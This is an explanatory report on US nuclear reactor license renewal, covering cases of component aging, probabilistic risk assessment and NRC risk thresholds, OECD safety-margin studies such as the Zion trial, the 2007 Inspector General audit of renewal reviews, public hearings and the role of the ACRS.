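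Davis-Besse is a pressurized-water reactor, and its cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. Tubes called nozzles pass through the reactor vessel's lid, called the vessel head, to connect the control rods to their drives. If a nozzle cracks, the water leaks out and evaporates, leaving acid that can eat into the steel.

In 2001, after inspectors found dangerous cracks in nozzles at another plant, the NRC wanted the most vulnerable reactors inspected by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait until its spring refueling outage. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency accepted a compromise that let it run until mid-February 2002.

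In March, workers repairing a nozzle discovered that acid had eaten a cavity more than six inches deep through the structural steel of the head. Only the thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed to hold pressure, was keeping the reactor's water in. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had a loss-of-coolant accident.

The last few weeks of delay probably made little difference to the size of the hole. FirstEnergy's larger failure was leaving acid deposits on the head after earlier outages, even though it had a program to find leaks and prevent this kind of corrosion. Rust particles also repeatedly clogged radiation monitor filters, and boric acid coated the air coolers inside the containment. People had explanations for each of these signs and did not connect them with a hole in the vessel head.

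For several years, ordinary regulation did not keep Davis-Besse's licensing basis adequate, contrary to the first principle of license renewal. The NRC later required more thorough inspections of vessel heads, and many owners replaced theirs with heads that had more resistant nozzles. The agency renewed Davis-Besse's license in 2015, which allows the plant to run until 2037.

Renewing Davis-Besse's license may have been reasonable, since the owner had replaced the damaged head and the NRC had strengthened the inspection rules. But an aging management program describes what the owner intends to inspect, and Davis-Besse had such a program on paper. A reviewer also needs evidence that workers can reach the metal, that they clean it well enough to see it, and that managers will shut down the plant if workers find damage. At Indian Point, the baffle bolt program found the damage because inspectors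 examined the bolts directly.

### Pipes that thin from the inside

Flow-accelerated corrosion can thin a steel pipe without obvious signs on the outside. Carbon steel in hot water forms an oxide layer that slows corrosion, but fast or turbulent water dissolves the layer and exposes fresh metal. The thinning tends to be worst just past bends, valves and narrow openings, so one part of a pipe can become dangerously thin while a nearby section stays sound.

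In December 1986, a bend in a large water pipe at the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia burst because its wall had thinned. Hot water flashed into steam and burned eight workers, four of whom died. The pipe was part of the system that supplies water for making steam, which is outside the reactor's main safety systems. Until then, the industry had looked for this kind of thinning mostly in pipes that carry wet steam, and much less in pipes full of water.

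After the accident at Surry, the NRC asked all plant owners to set up programs to monitor pipe thinning. An owner typically uses a computer model to estimate where the metal is thinning fastest, measures the pipe walls there with ultrasound, and uses the measurements to correct the model. Owners could manage the problem the accident exposed, and Surry's two reactors, which started up in the early 1970s, now have licenses to run for 80 years.

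Japanese operators inspected for thinning too, but in August 2004 a similar pipe burst at Mihama 3, killing five workers and injuring six. Many of them were preparing for an outage due to begin a few days later. The pipe failed just past a plate with a narrow opening, where engineers would expect thinning. That section had been missing from the inspection list since the reactor started up in 1976, and nobody had ever measured its thickness. The owner had noticed the omission and planned to inspect the section during the coming outage.

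The wall was about 10 millimeters thick when new and needed to be at least 4.7. At its thinnest point, it was down to about 0.4. If it had thinned at a steady rate, it would have passed the minimum in the early 1990s, more than a decade before it burst, and a single measurement in those years could have revealed the danger.

Someone had to compare the inspection list with the drawings, or with the lists at similar plants, to find what was missing, because inspecting the listed places more often would not have revealed it. The list needs the same check after an uprate, because faster flow can move the worst thinning to a place where earlier measurements gave no cause for concern.

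### How far a good record can be trusted

Individual accidents show how equipment fails, but not how often. After the Quad Cities failures, owners of boiling-water reactors surveyed plants with extended uprates and reviewed a database kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's safety organization. They gave the NRC the results in May 2004, as Reyes noted.

A rate from such a survey depends on how thoroughly owners have inspected their dryers. Before its uprate, Quad Cities did not have to inspect its dryers regularly, so the NRC could not tell whether Unit 2's dryer had already cracked. Once the failures became known, owners inspected more closely and were bound to find more cracks, including some unrelated to higher power. A survey based on moisture readings, on the other hand, can miss cracks. It would have missed those in Dresden 2's dryer in 2003, because the moisture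 in the steam had not risen.

Comparing uprated plants with others is also difficult. Owners do not choose plants for uprates at random, and they often replace old equipment at the same time. A lower failure rate after an uprate could come from the new equipment, and a higher one from closer inspection. The damage was very different even between Dresden and Quad Cities, which had similar reactors, the same owner and almost the same increase in power.

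A few successful examples are weak evidence that the next change will go well. When Exelon applied for the Quad Cities uprate, it and the NRC staff could point to earlier extended uprates at Monticello, Hatch and Duane Arnold, according to the NRC. Those plants have four reactors between them, and Duane Arnold had received its approval only that year. If one extended uprate in ten caused vibration that broke a steam dryer, and the reactors were independent, the chance that all four would avoid this damage is 0.9^4, or about 66 percent. All four could easily have run without trouble even if the risk was quite high.

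Operating experience is a much more limited guide to rare accidents. If 100 similar reactors ran for 40 years without a vessel failure, those 4,000 reactor-years would show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 4,000, or one in 1,300 per reactor-year. The alternative vessel rule uses a limit of one in a million. To demonstrate that by experience alone, the 100 reactors would have to run for 30,000 years without a failure, and without aging or being modified in any way that affected the risk.

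## Risk models and the sum of many changes

Core damage happens too rarely for analysts to measure its frequency directly, so they calculate that frequency from failures common enough to count. An owner can record how often a plant loses outside power or a diesel generator fails to start. A probabilistic risk assessment combines such figures into a core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per year at one reactor.

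### From equipment failures to core damage

The analyst begins with an event that disturbs the plant and draws a tree of what could happen next, branching wherever a safety system or an operator succeeds or fails. Each path through the tree is called a sequence. A second diagram, called a fault tree, traces each system failure back to the failed parts and human errors that could cause it. In one of the main accident sequences listed in Sandia's 1984 review of the Zion risk study, the plant loses outside power, then loses the water that cools its safety equipment, and does not get power back within four hours.

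Suppose a plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. It has two diesel generators, and each fails to start 2 percent of the time. If the failures were independent, both generators would fail 0.04 percent of the time. But a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel or the same maintenance error, could disable both, so the analyst adds 0.1 percentage point. Without the diesels, operators have four hours to restore power before the core is damaged, and a 10 percent chance of failing to do so.

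frequency of this sequence = 0.03 × 0.0014 × 0.10 = 4.2 in a million per year

The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage, and a full model may have thousands of sequences.

A 20 percent uprate would boil the water away faster and cut the four hours to about three hours and 20 minutes. If restoration times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that power is still out by then is 14.7 percent, and the frequency of the sequence rises to 6.2 in a million. The diesels and the grid are as reliable as before, so the whole increase of 2 in a million comes from having 40 minutes less to restore power.

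### How much added risk the NRC accepts

Plant owners who use risk estimates to support a change to the licensing basis usually follow the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). The guide's risk thresholds come from the agency's safety goals, which set the acceptable risk from a plant at 0.1 percent of the other risks the public faces.

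| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | NRC's usual position |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million ("very small") | Considers the change without requiring a figure for the total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 ("small") | Considers the change if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider the change |

A similar set of thresholds, each ten times lower, covers the frequency of a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get to safety. The NRC describes the boundaries as deliberately blurry because risk models are too approximate to support a sharp line. The hypothetical uprate, which adds 2 in a million to the yearly core damage frequency, would need the plant's total to be below 1 in 10,000.

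Besides a low risk estimate, approval requires that the change comply with the regulations, preserve defense in depth and leave sufficient safety margins, and that the owner monitor its effects. The NRC acknowledges that it could have allowed larger risk increases and still protected the public adequately. It chose a stricter policy because of the uncertainties and because new safety issues keep emerging even in a mature industry.

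The owner has to consider how the change affects defense in depth, including whether it upsets the balance between preventing accidents and containing them, relies too heavily on procedures to make up for weaker equipment, or makes safety systems less independent. The commissioners ordered clearer guidance on defense in depth in 2011, when they settled the dispute over containment pressure credit. Even if a risk model showed that a pipe break and an open containment would almost never coincide, the owner would still have to address the dependence between the barriers.

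The requirement for sufficient margin is less demanding. An owner can satisfy it by showing that the plant still meets the applicable codes and the acceptance limits in its safety analysis, even if the results have moved closer to those limits.

The thresholds also apply to each application separately, so an owner could make ten changes that each add 0.9 in a million. Together they would add 9 in a million, close to the most the NRC would normally consider in a single change. To guard against this, the NRC wants owners to include past changes in the risk model and to report the effects of any approved or pending changes that the model does not yet reflect. It also reviews requests that combine several changes, and it does not want owners to offset a higher risk from likely events with a lower risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. But the NRC sets no separate limit on the running total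 of increases, only a guideline for the plant's total risk.

The guide does not cover changes that owners approve themselves, but the NRC's 2026 proposal would bring risk figures into the change rule. For some new designs not cooled by ordinary water, the agency has already endorsed a risk-based alternative to the rule's criteria (Federal Register, 2026).

### Why distance is not probability

A core damage frequency is a probability per year, while the margins in an accident analysis are measured in degrees or pounds per square inch. To convert one into the other, an analyst has to know the uncertainty in both the load, which is the stress an accident puts on a barrier, and the capacity, which is the stress at which the barrier fails. Nuclear Engineering International notes that the load varies with the type of accident, while the capacity may vary less because it depends on the physical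 design.

If both follow normal distributions and are independent, the probability of failure depends on the gap between their means, divided by their combined standard deviation:

β = (mean capacity − mean load) / √(σ_load² + σ_capacity²)

The load exceeds the capacity about 3 times in 100,000 at β = 4 and about 130 times in 100,000 at β = 3. Shrinking the gap by a quarter therefore makes failure about 40 times as likely.

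A hypothetical containment has an acceptance limit of 75 psi and would fail at about 100 psi, with a standard deviation of 8 psi. A pipe break would raise the pressure inside to about 60 psi, with a standard deviation of 6 psi.

| Invented containment | Mean load | Gap to mean capacity | Combined standard deviation | Chance of failure in the accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plant | 60 psi | 40 psi | 10 psi | 3 in 100,000 |
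| Load rises by 10 psi | 70 psi | 30 psi | 10 psi | 1.3 in 1,000 |
| Load is less certain (σ = 11 psi) | 60 psi | 40 psi | 13.6 psi | 1.6 in 1,000 |

The mean load is below the limit in every row. The last row has the same mean load as the first, but failure is about 50 times as likely because the analyst knows less about the load.

These are probabilities of failure if the pipe breaks. If it breaks once in 10,000 years, the frequency of containment failure rises from about 3 in a billion to 130 in a billion per year, which may still be acceptable. A similar loss of margin in a more common accident would matter much more. The very small probabilities also depend on the shape of the curve far from its center, where engineers have almost no data. If extreme loads are more common than a normal distribution implies, the true chance of failure could be many times higher than 3 in 100,000.

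### Changes that each pass alone

An owner may extend a plant's life, raise its power, burn its fuel longer and refuel less often. Higher burnup, meaning more energy from each ton of fuel, leaves the cladding and pellets in worse condition at the end of their use. Refueling less often puts more time between the outages in which workers inspect equipment. When the owner analyzes each change by itself, it may satisfy every requirement, including the thresholds for added risk.

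The invented containment shows how the combined effect of two changes can exceed the sum of their separate effects. Suppose an uprate raises the load by 5 psi and corrosion lowers the capacity by 5 psi. Either change alone would raise the chance of failure from about 0.3 to 2.3 in 10,000, an increase of 2. Together they would raise it to 13.5 in 10,000, an increase of about 13, which is more than three times the sum of the separate increases. This happens because the probability of failure climbs faster as the gap between load and capacity narrows, not because the uprate makes the corrosion worse.

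Traditional accident analysis gives no way to add up such effects over a whole plant. The margins are in different physical units, so nobody can sum them into one margin for the plant, as Izquierdo Rocha, Hortal Reymundo and colleagues explain in *The Problem of Safety Margin Assessment within the Risk-Informed Regulation* (2017), an account from Spain's nuclear regulator.

An ordinary risk assessment doesn't solve the problem either, because it sorts outcomes only into success and core damage. If two of three pumps are enough to keep the core intact, the model counts two pumps as a success whether the cladding would peak at 1,500°F or 2,150°F. An uprate that raised the peak from 1,500°F to 2,150°F could use up most of the margin below the limit without changing the core damage frequency.

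### The Safety Margins Action Plan

The international group that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency set up in 2003 tried to combine the two kinds of analysis. It proposed to take the many sequences from a risk assessment and simulate each one with the realistic methods that analysts use for design-basis accidents. Instead of asking whether one run passes, the analyst would estimate how often runs exceed an acceptance limit:

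frequency of exceeding the limit = sum over sequences of (frequency of sequence × chance that it exceeds the limit)

Suppose a sequence occurs once in 100,000 years, and an analyst simulates it 200 times, varying the break size, the pump flow and the operators' response times within plausible ranges. If 20 runs exceed 2,200°F, the sequence adds 1 in a million per year to the estimated frequency of exceeding that temperature. If 30 runs exceed it after an uprate, the contribution rises to 1.5 in a million. Unlike a success-or-failure model, this method shows a loss of margin before the typical run fails.

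An uprate or aging can also change the tree itself, by making some starting events more likely or by requiring an extra pump. One of the group's OECD working papers covers how to update the events and trees after such changes. The 2007 final report included two trial applications. One dealt with the pressure that emergency pumps need at their inlets, and the other, by Korean specialists, dealt with cladding temperature after an uprate.

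The group's full method compares a range of loads with a range of capacities. Analysts seldom know the capacity distribution, so they may use the acceptance limit instead and count every result above it as a failure. This is pessimistic, but it also treats capacity as fixed, so the calculated frequency would not change if aging weakened a barrier and the limit stayed the same.

### The trial at Zion

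A follow-up group, SM2A, tested the method on a bigger problem. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margin Evaluation*, the agency's committee originally wanted a study of how a proposed American rule on loss-of-coolant accidents would affect margins. The participants, from ten countries, concluded that a rule does not change any margin until an owner changes a plant, so they decided to study a hypothetical 10 percent uprate instead.

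The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Task Group on Safety Margin Applications and Assessment (SM2A)* divides the work into defining the starting conditions, choosing accident sequences from the event trees, and simulating those sequences with an uncertainty analysis. The participants chose the Zion nuclear plant because it had closed, so the results could not affect anyone's license, and because a risk model of the plant was public. They assumed that the owner would spread power more evenly through the core, so the hottest fuel would run no hotter than before the uprate.

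To limit the number of simulations, the group looked for sequences close to the border between success and core damage. Sequences that already dominated the risk were less useful, because they usually ended in core damage with or without the uprate. The group also dropped sequences with frequencies below 1 in 10 million per year. Izquierdo Rocha and colleagues say that this cutoff would be too high for a real assessment, and that analyzing only one limit, the 2,200°F cladding temperature, would be unacceptable outside a trial. The group had hoped to include a second limit, on heat transfer from fuel to water, but lacked time and a suitable risk model.

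| Scenario | Times over 2,200°F per million years, original power | At 110% power | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium pipe break | 0.84 | 1.64 | 0.80 |
| Loss of outside power and feedwater | 2.81 | 3.29 | 0.48 |
| Loss of cooling water to equipment | 1.34 | 1.46 | 0.12 |
| Large pipe break | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.00003 |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0 |
| Turbine trip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
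| Loss of main feedwater | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For three further scenarios, the participants estimated increases far below 0.1 per million years without a full uncertainty analysis.

The frequency for a medium pipe break nearly doubled, while the large break, the standard worst case in licensing, added hardly any risk. One reason may be that the participants kept the hottest fuel at its old power. An owner who reanalyzed only the large break would have missed almost all of the added risk in these results.

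The sequences that contributed most to the increase involved uncertain delays before operators acted or restored a failed system. In *Application of the Integrated Safety Assessment Methodology to Sequences*, Queral, Ibanez and colleagues mapped the combinations of delays that would take the cladding over its limit after a loss of cooling water. An operator who is late with one action may still prevent core damage by taking another early. Higher power can make a previously safe combination of delays unsafe.

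The results therefore depend on what analysts assume about long delays, for which they have few measurements. Suppose the core is damaged if operators take more than 60 minutes to act, and an uprate cuts this limit to 50 minutes. An analyst who assumes that any delay between 10 and 50 minutes is equally likely will calculate zero risk in both cases. If delays instead follow an exponential distribution with the same 30-minute average, the chance that operators act too late rises from 13.5 to 18.9 percent. The participants warned that distributions without a long tail could wrongly give a risk of zero.

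### Where the participants' methods differed

Each organization chose its own simulation programs and its own way of handling uncertainty, and the participants decided that their results were too different to add together. The increases in the table add up to about 1.4 in a million per year, slightly above the NRC's threshold for a very small increase, but this total is a poor estimate of the uprate's effect because the methods were mixed and the cutoff was high. The exercise also could not show how much two teams' results would have differed for the same accident, because organizations that studied the same scenario worked on it together.

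Specialists also disagree about whether to separate uncertainty due to chance, such as how long operators take to act on a given day, from uncertainty due to ignorance, such as not knowing how well steam cools a damaged core. Some think that mixing the two can make results misleading, while others regard both as degrees of belief. The action plan had recommended separating them, but that requires repeating the whole set of simulations for each plausible state of knowledge, and the Zion group did not have the resources to do so.

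The group reasonably argued that if a simulation's estimate of steam cooling is wrong, it will be wrong both before and after the uprate. Much of the error should therefore cancel when the analyst subtracts one frequency from the other, which supports using the shortcut. The error would not cancel if the analyst compared the plant's total risk with a limit.

The participants concluded that the method could evaluate how several combined changes affect safety margins. The exercise only partly supports this, because it covered a single uprate with the acceptance limit held fixed. It did not combine higher power with older materials or longer-burned fuel, the combination that had first worried regulators. The participants also did not settle whether the results would justify the effort.

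### Work at Idaho National Laboratory

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory have developed a similar approach, called risk-informed safety margin characterization. The laboratory's RAVEN software runs a plant simulation many times with different inputs and failures. EPRI has promoted the work as a way to support longer operation. *A Perspective on the Use of Risk Informed Safety Margin Characterization* (Hess, 2014) applied the approach to hypothetical extended uprates, examining a loss of feedwater at a pressurized-water reactor and a complete loss of alternating-current power at a boiling-water reactor.

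Idaho National Laboratory has also used these methods to study new kinds of cladding designed to survive accidents better, including zirconium tubes with a chromium coating. The researchers examined small pipe breaks, steam-line breaks and several other events. The University of Wisconsin compared the results of two simulation programs for a loss of all alternating-current power. Such a comparison can reveal an error in one program, but not a mistaken assumption that both share.

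The Zion results depended heavily on time estimates. In *Assessment of Timing Parameters Used in Risk Assessments*, Lawrence and Kadambi (2022) look for places where better estimates could increase safety margin and make it easier for plants to show compliance. If a risk model is based on operators having 30 minutes and a better simulation shows that they have 45, the calculated risk falls even though the plant has not changed, just as it does with a more realistic accident model.

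Spain's regulator built its own tools to check the calculations that owners submit. Similar software can help an owner find margin to use or help a regulator find where margin is missing, and who pays for the work may affect which accident sequences are examined.

### Failures that nobody put in the model

The main objection to all these methods is that analysts can assign probabilities only to failures someone has thought of. Before the Quad Cities uprate, a risk model would not have included the steam resonance that broke the dryer and damaged relief valves. The NRC acknowledges this limitation, which it calls "completeness uncertainty", and says the size of an omitted risk is difficult or impossible to determine. The influence of an organization's performance, which was a large part of the danger at Davis-Besse, is the NRC's example of something analysts cannot yet model explicitly.

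The Union of Concerned Scientists concluded that plant risk assessments were seriously flawed and that owners and regulators were using them in ways that increased the threat to the public. Even so, a risk model that leaves out a failure can give a good estimate of how much risk a change adds, unless the change itself creates or worsens that failure. Large uprates and new equipment are the changes most likely to do that. This is a good reason to keep the separate requirement for defense in depth, because an independent barrier can work against a failure that nobody predicted.

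Aging is also hard to model because the usual models assume that standby equipment has a constant chance of failing when needed and that events that can start an accident occur at a constant average rate. Analysts can update both figures from plant records, but those records describe younger equipment than the plant will have in 20 years. They also contain few failures of passive parts, such as vessels and concrete walls, from which to calculate a rate.

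Analysts can include aging in a risk model if they know how a structure deteriorates. NRC report NUREG/CR-6425 did this for earthquake risk, using the Zion plant as an example, and found that plausible deterioration of structures roughly doubled the probability of core damage. That is a large effect to leave out of a decision about longer operation, though it depends on the deterioration the analysts assumed.

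Regulators can partly check risk models against operating experience. In 1978 a review group, the Lewis Committee, urged the NRC to make more use of operating data, including events that could have been the first steps toward an accident. The agency now analyzes such events, called precursors, partly to learn whether its risk models are adequate. Core damage may be too rare to count, but analysts can count precursors such as a loss of outside power followed by the failure of one diesel generator. If one kind of precursor occurs much more often than a model predicts, they can correct the model before an accident happens.

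Such checks become more important as the NRC relies more on risk figures. In August 2026 it asked for public comment on its *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026) for staff who review risk assessments. A reviewer can compare the model's failure rates with plant records and check whether its trees match the installed equipment. To find a missing branch, the reviewer needs someone who knows the plant well enough to think of a failure that the owner's analysts missed.

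## Audits, hearings and independent review

An NRC reviewer has to look beyond what the owner submitted to find a failure that the owner's analysts missed. In 2006 the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, checked whether staff reviewing license renewals were doing this.

### The 2007 audit

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's License Renewal Program* (2007) focused on operating experience, one of the ten elements of every aging management program. Operating experience means what had already gone wrong at a plant and how the owner had dealt with it. The auditors picked 13 applications from September 2000 to January 2006 and 11 kinds of program. They compared each owner's account with what NRC staff later wrote in their reports, and graded 458 passages.

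| Grade | What the NRC passage contained | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Details of the staff's method and independent support for their conclusion | 11 | 2.4% |
| Yellow | Mainly the owner's own account, or a review limited to the application and interviews | 288 | 62.9% |
| Red | No method, or no specific support for the conclusion | 159 | 34.7% |

Of the yellow passages, 191 repeated the application word for word or almost word for word. The auditors added these to the red passages and concluded that about 76 percent of the passages contained no substantive comment from the NRC.

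For example, the owner of the Millstone plant wrote that pipe replacements had generally declined since it set up its program against flow-accelerated corrosion. This kind of corrosion thins pipes, and it caused the pipe bursts at Surry and Mihama. The NRC's report stated that its team had reviewed operating experience, then repeated the owner's sentence almost word for word. NRC staff explained that owners may copy text from the agency's catalogue of accepted programs, and that staff may then copy the application. That could explain identical descriptions of a standard program, but a trend at Millstone can hardly have come from a generic catalogue.

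The reports improved. In the five applications from 2000 to 2003, 56 percent of passages were red, compared with 22 percent in the eight later ones. But the green share rose only from 0.6 to 3.5 percent, so staff were writing more about their reviews but still rarely gave independent support for their conclusions.

The auditors chose the applications by judgment rather than at random and described their grades as subjective, so the 76 percent is not an estimate for all renewal reviews. A copied sentence also doesn't prove that nobody checked it, and the auditors acknowledged that staff might have done independent work without recording it.

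### What the reviewers had checked

Reviewers told the auditors that they generally did not search the owner's corrective-action database, where plant workers record problems and repairs. One thought it was the owner's job to report anything unusual, and another found the searches too time-consuming or the databases too hard to learn. Some of their managers had expected them to search it.

The Inspector General's staff tried searching the databases at two sites. They had never used the databases before, and at each site they needed about five hours to learn the system and search the records of three plants. They found several matters at each plant that deserved follow-up questions. A search like this cannot validate a whole program, but it was a quick check that reviewers were leaving out.

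The auditors had become interested in these records because of Oconee, a South Carolina plant whose licenses the NRC renewed in 2000. The owner's application mentioned that it had repaired minor local failures of the coatings inside the containment. Loose paint could clog the screens that protect emergency pumps after an accident. NRC inspectors read the program documents, talked to an engineer and reported that they had verified the program. But the owner's database had 20 entries about degraded coatings between 1995 and 2003, and the coatings were still deteriorating in spring 2004.

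Only eight of those entries date from before the renewal, and they might be consistent with minor local failures. If the reviewers had seen them, they might still have made the same decision, but they would have had reason to ask whether the program was working.

The NRC's handling of documents made its reports harder to check later. Managers told the audit teams not to remove owners' documents from the plant, partly because a lawyer had warned that the agency might have to release them to the public or in a hearing. Some reviewers took documents anyway, while others relied on notes and memory. Regional inspectors could take documents but normally disposed of them after writing their reports.

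### The NRC's response

The Inspector General considered the renewal process comprehensive overall and made eight recommendations. The NRC accepted seven in October 2007, in a letter that the Vermont Department of Public Service (2008) attached to a legal filing. The agency promised standards for writing reports and for reviewing operating experience by April 2008. In January 2008 the Inspector General marked the seven recommendations "resolved", which meant that the plans were acceptable and that it would close each recommendation only after seeing the finished work.

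One of the seven concerned the inspections after renewal that check whether owners have kept their promises. The first plants were due to pass 40 years in 2009. At a meeting in January 2007, one senior manager told owners they had until the end of the original license to keep those promises, but another said the work should be complete two years earlier so that inspectors could check it. The auditors also warned that the NRC had no plan to review newly created programs as thoroughly as those that already existed when the owner applied.

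The NRC rejected the eighth recommendation, on changing standards. In November 2006 it had told new applicants with a certain type of steel containment to add a program for areas that inspectors could not reach, but it had not evaluated whether plants with renewed licenses should do the same. The Inspector General wanted the agency to justify such changes under the backfit rule, which limits new requirements for existing plants. NRC staff answered that the rule does not protect applicants, because they are voluntarily seeking a new license. That is reasonable for applicants, but it does not explain why two similar containments should have different programs because one owner applied earlier.

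In January 2008 nine advocacy groups asked the NRC to suspend four renewal reviews, including those for Oyster Creek and Vermont Yankee, until the agency corrected the problems. Vermont asked the staff to search Vermont Yankee's database themselves and to mark any text they took from the application. The commissioners denied the groups' petition that October, with one dissenting in part. The NRC's *Affirmation Session* (2008), a transcript of the vote, records no discussion.

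### Why there are so few refusals

The NRC had renewed the licenses of 48 reactors by April 2007 and 94 by January 2022. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, a 2026 Columbia University study by Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, reports 89 approvals by July 2025, apparently counted on a different basis.

A few applications were not approved. The NRC returned the first application for Beaver Valley in 2005 because it was inadequate, and approved a later version. The owner of Crystal River in Florida withdrew its application in 2013 after deciding to close the damaged plant. PG&E withdrew its application for Diablo Canyon in 2018, when it planned to close the plant, and applied again after California decided to keep the plant open. The NRC has apparently never refused a renewal on safety grounds.

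Either lax or strict reviews could produce such a record. In 2007 owners typically spent about two years and $20 million preparing an application, so an owner who expected to fail had good reason not to apply. Yankee Rowe closed before its owner could seek renewal. Other owners make repairs, make promises or redo analyses during the review, as Entergy did when it recalculated fatigue at Vermont Yankee.

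Suppose that ten owners considering renewal each have a plant with a serious aging problem. If reviewers are strict, six of the owners might decide not to apply, and the other four might fix the problem during the review. If reviewers are lax, all ten might apply and get their licenses without fixing anything. Reviewers refuse nobody in either case. To tell strict reviews from lax ones, one would need to know what owners changed because of the review and which problems reviewers missed.

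Challenges can have effects that the record of approvals does not show. At Oyster Creek, in New Jersey, corrosion had thinned the steel containment, and opponents challenged the owner's inspection plan. The owner then made a new promise to inspect the most damaged area at the next refueling outage and once every ten years after that. According to the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), a licensing board ruled that this promise made the challenge moot and gave the opponents 20 days to respond. According to the NRC, the board later rejected their case against renewal.

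### What opponents may contest

People who live near a plant can ask for a hearing on its renewal. They must identify a specific dispute with the application and support it with facts or expert opinion. A safety dispute must fall within the scope of the aging review. At the time of the Inspector General's audit, none of the renewals granted had gone through a hearing.

Local officials have tried to widen this scope. Andrew Spano, the executive of the New York county that contains Indian Point, and Joseph Scarpelli, mayor of a New Jersey town about 18 miles from Oyster Creek, petitioned the NRC to change the renewal rules. Spano cited the large population nearby, leaks of radioactive material and the difficulty of evacuation. The NRC rejected both petitions.

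NRC's *Denial of Petition for Rulemaking*, a response to a different petitioner, cites the inspections, enforcement and upgrades that continue throughout a plant's life. This is consistent with the first principle of license renewal, under which an inadequate evacuation plan is a matter for ordinary regulation.

Vermont's lawyers argued that the narrow scope of hearings makes the quality of the staff's work more important. If the rules keep a safety question out of the hearing, only the staff can deal with it, and the 2007 audit had just cast doubt on how much they checked. People can still petition the NRC to act against an owner, but a petition doesn't give them a right to a hearing. Friends of the Earth waited more than three years for the final decision on its San Onofre petition.

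The renewal review also relies on routine oversight to cover active parts, such as pumps and motors, which it excludes. In October 2013 the Inspector General described the NRC's oversight of aging in those parts as "not focused or coordinated", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plants and Nuclear Excuses*. This criticism weakens the assumption behind the exclusion, though it does not show that pumps were failing more often.

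Even if ordinary regulation works well, license renewal is one of the few times members of the public can make a plant's owner defend its safety case before judges. A narrow scope limits what they can learn from the hearing.

### The environmental reviews

Federal law also requires the NRC to consider the environmental effects of renewal. The agency says that since 1996 it has settled its findings on many of these effects in one generic statement for all plants, and that it examines the rest plant by plant.

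In February 2022 the commissioners ruled in a case about Turkey Point, a Florida plant, that the 2013 version of the statement did not cover second renewals, because the regulation referred to owners seeking an "initial" renewed license. According to the NRC, the ruling reversed the commissioners' earlier reading and disrupted two renewed licenses it had already issued. The agency moved the end dates of Turkey Point's licenses back to the early 2030s while its staff did another environmental review. A 2024 rule updated the statement and extended it to second renewals.

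The reversal was based on legal interpretation and had nothing to do with the plant's condition, but it shows that opponents can sometimes undo an NRC approval.

Opponents had less success in July 2026, when a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's use of a generic analysis of severe accidents in license renewals (Patel, 2026, *Federal Court Upholds NRC's Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*). A generic analysis spares the agency from repeating the same work for every plant, but it makes it harder for opponents to argue that an accident would be unusually harmful at a particular site.

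### What the ACRS adds

The ACRS gives the commissioners a second opinion on the staff's work. It has up to 15 part-time members, who normally meet in public. Bowen and colleagues, who include the former NRC chairman Richard Meserve, say the committee considers a plant's safety as a whole, whereas the staff tend to check compliance one area at a time. The commissioners settle disagreements between the committee and the staff, as they did over containment pressure.

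In September 2025 the ACRS considered the restart of Palisades, a Michigan plant that had closed in 2022 and had cracks in its steam generator tubes. Local residents called in to the meeting to raise concerns. The committee found the restart plan sound, but it warned that conditions particular to Palisades might have made cracking more common and advised the NRC staff on how to respond.

Bowen and colleagues also credit the ACRS with contributions on aging, uprates and license renewal, but they give no example of a renewal whose outcome it changed. The committee supported the Quad Cities uprate without recognizing the danger from vibration.

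Most of the committee's reviews probably change little. In reviewing six early site permits, which approve a location for a future reactor, it recommended further action only once, when it asked for more detail on explosions from accidents on the Mississippi River. If renewal reviews are similar, their benefit comes from the occasional case that is hard to identify in advance.

ACRS reviews appear to take modest amounts of time and money. Bowen and colleagues found that the reviews took about 3 to 11 percent of the time needed to license new reactors. They put the average cost of a committee report of any kind at $183,000 to $245,000, not counting the time that owners and NRC staff spent on it. For renewals, the committee had already dropped a preliminary meeting and shortened the main one, which cut the time owners and staff spent with the committee by two-thirds.

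Even so, the Columbia researchers would end automatic ACRS reviews of renewals for existing light-water reactors, because the process is now familiar. The committee would review a renewal only for a particular reason, such as a technical concern, and would decide for itself when to do so. The researchers point out that NRC staff might prefer to avoid having their analysis examined, which is a good reason not to let the staff choose what the committee reviews.

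### The November 2026 rule

As of June 2026, eCFR's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* still required every renewal application to go to the committee. The NRC had nevertheless exempted the Perry and Clinton plants, citing Executive Order 14300, which directs the agency to cut the committee's work to the legal minimum and focus its licensing reviews on truly novel issues. Bowen and colleagues think the NRC should change its rule rather than keep exempting itself from it.

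On November 12 the NRC announced that its advisory committee would concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies (reprinted in Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Greg Halnon, the committee's chairman, supported the change.

The announcement is mainly about advanced reactors and does not mention license renewal. But few renewals would involve novel technology, so skipping the committee's review may become normal. The announcement also does not specify who would decide whether an application warrants that review.

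The NRC issued the change as a direct final rule, a procedure for changes an agency expects to be uncontroversial. The rule takes effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments. It was not in force on December 5 and could take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest.

### Twelve months for a renewal

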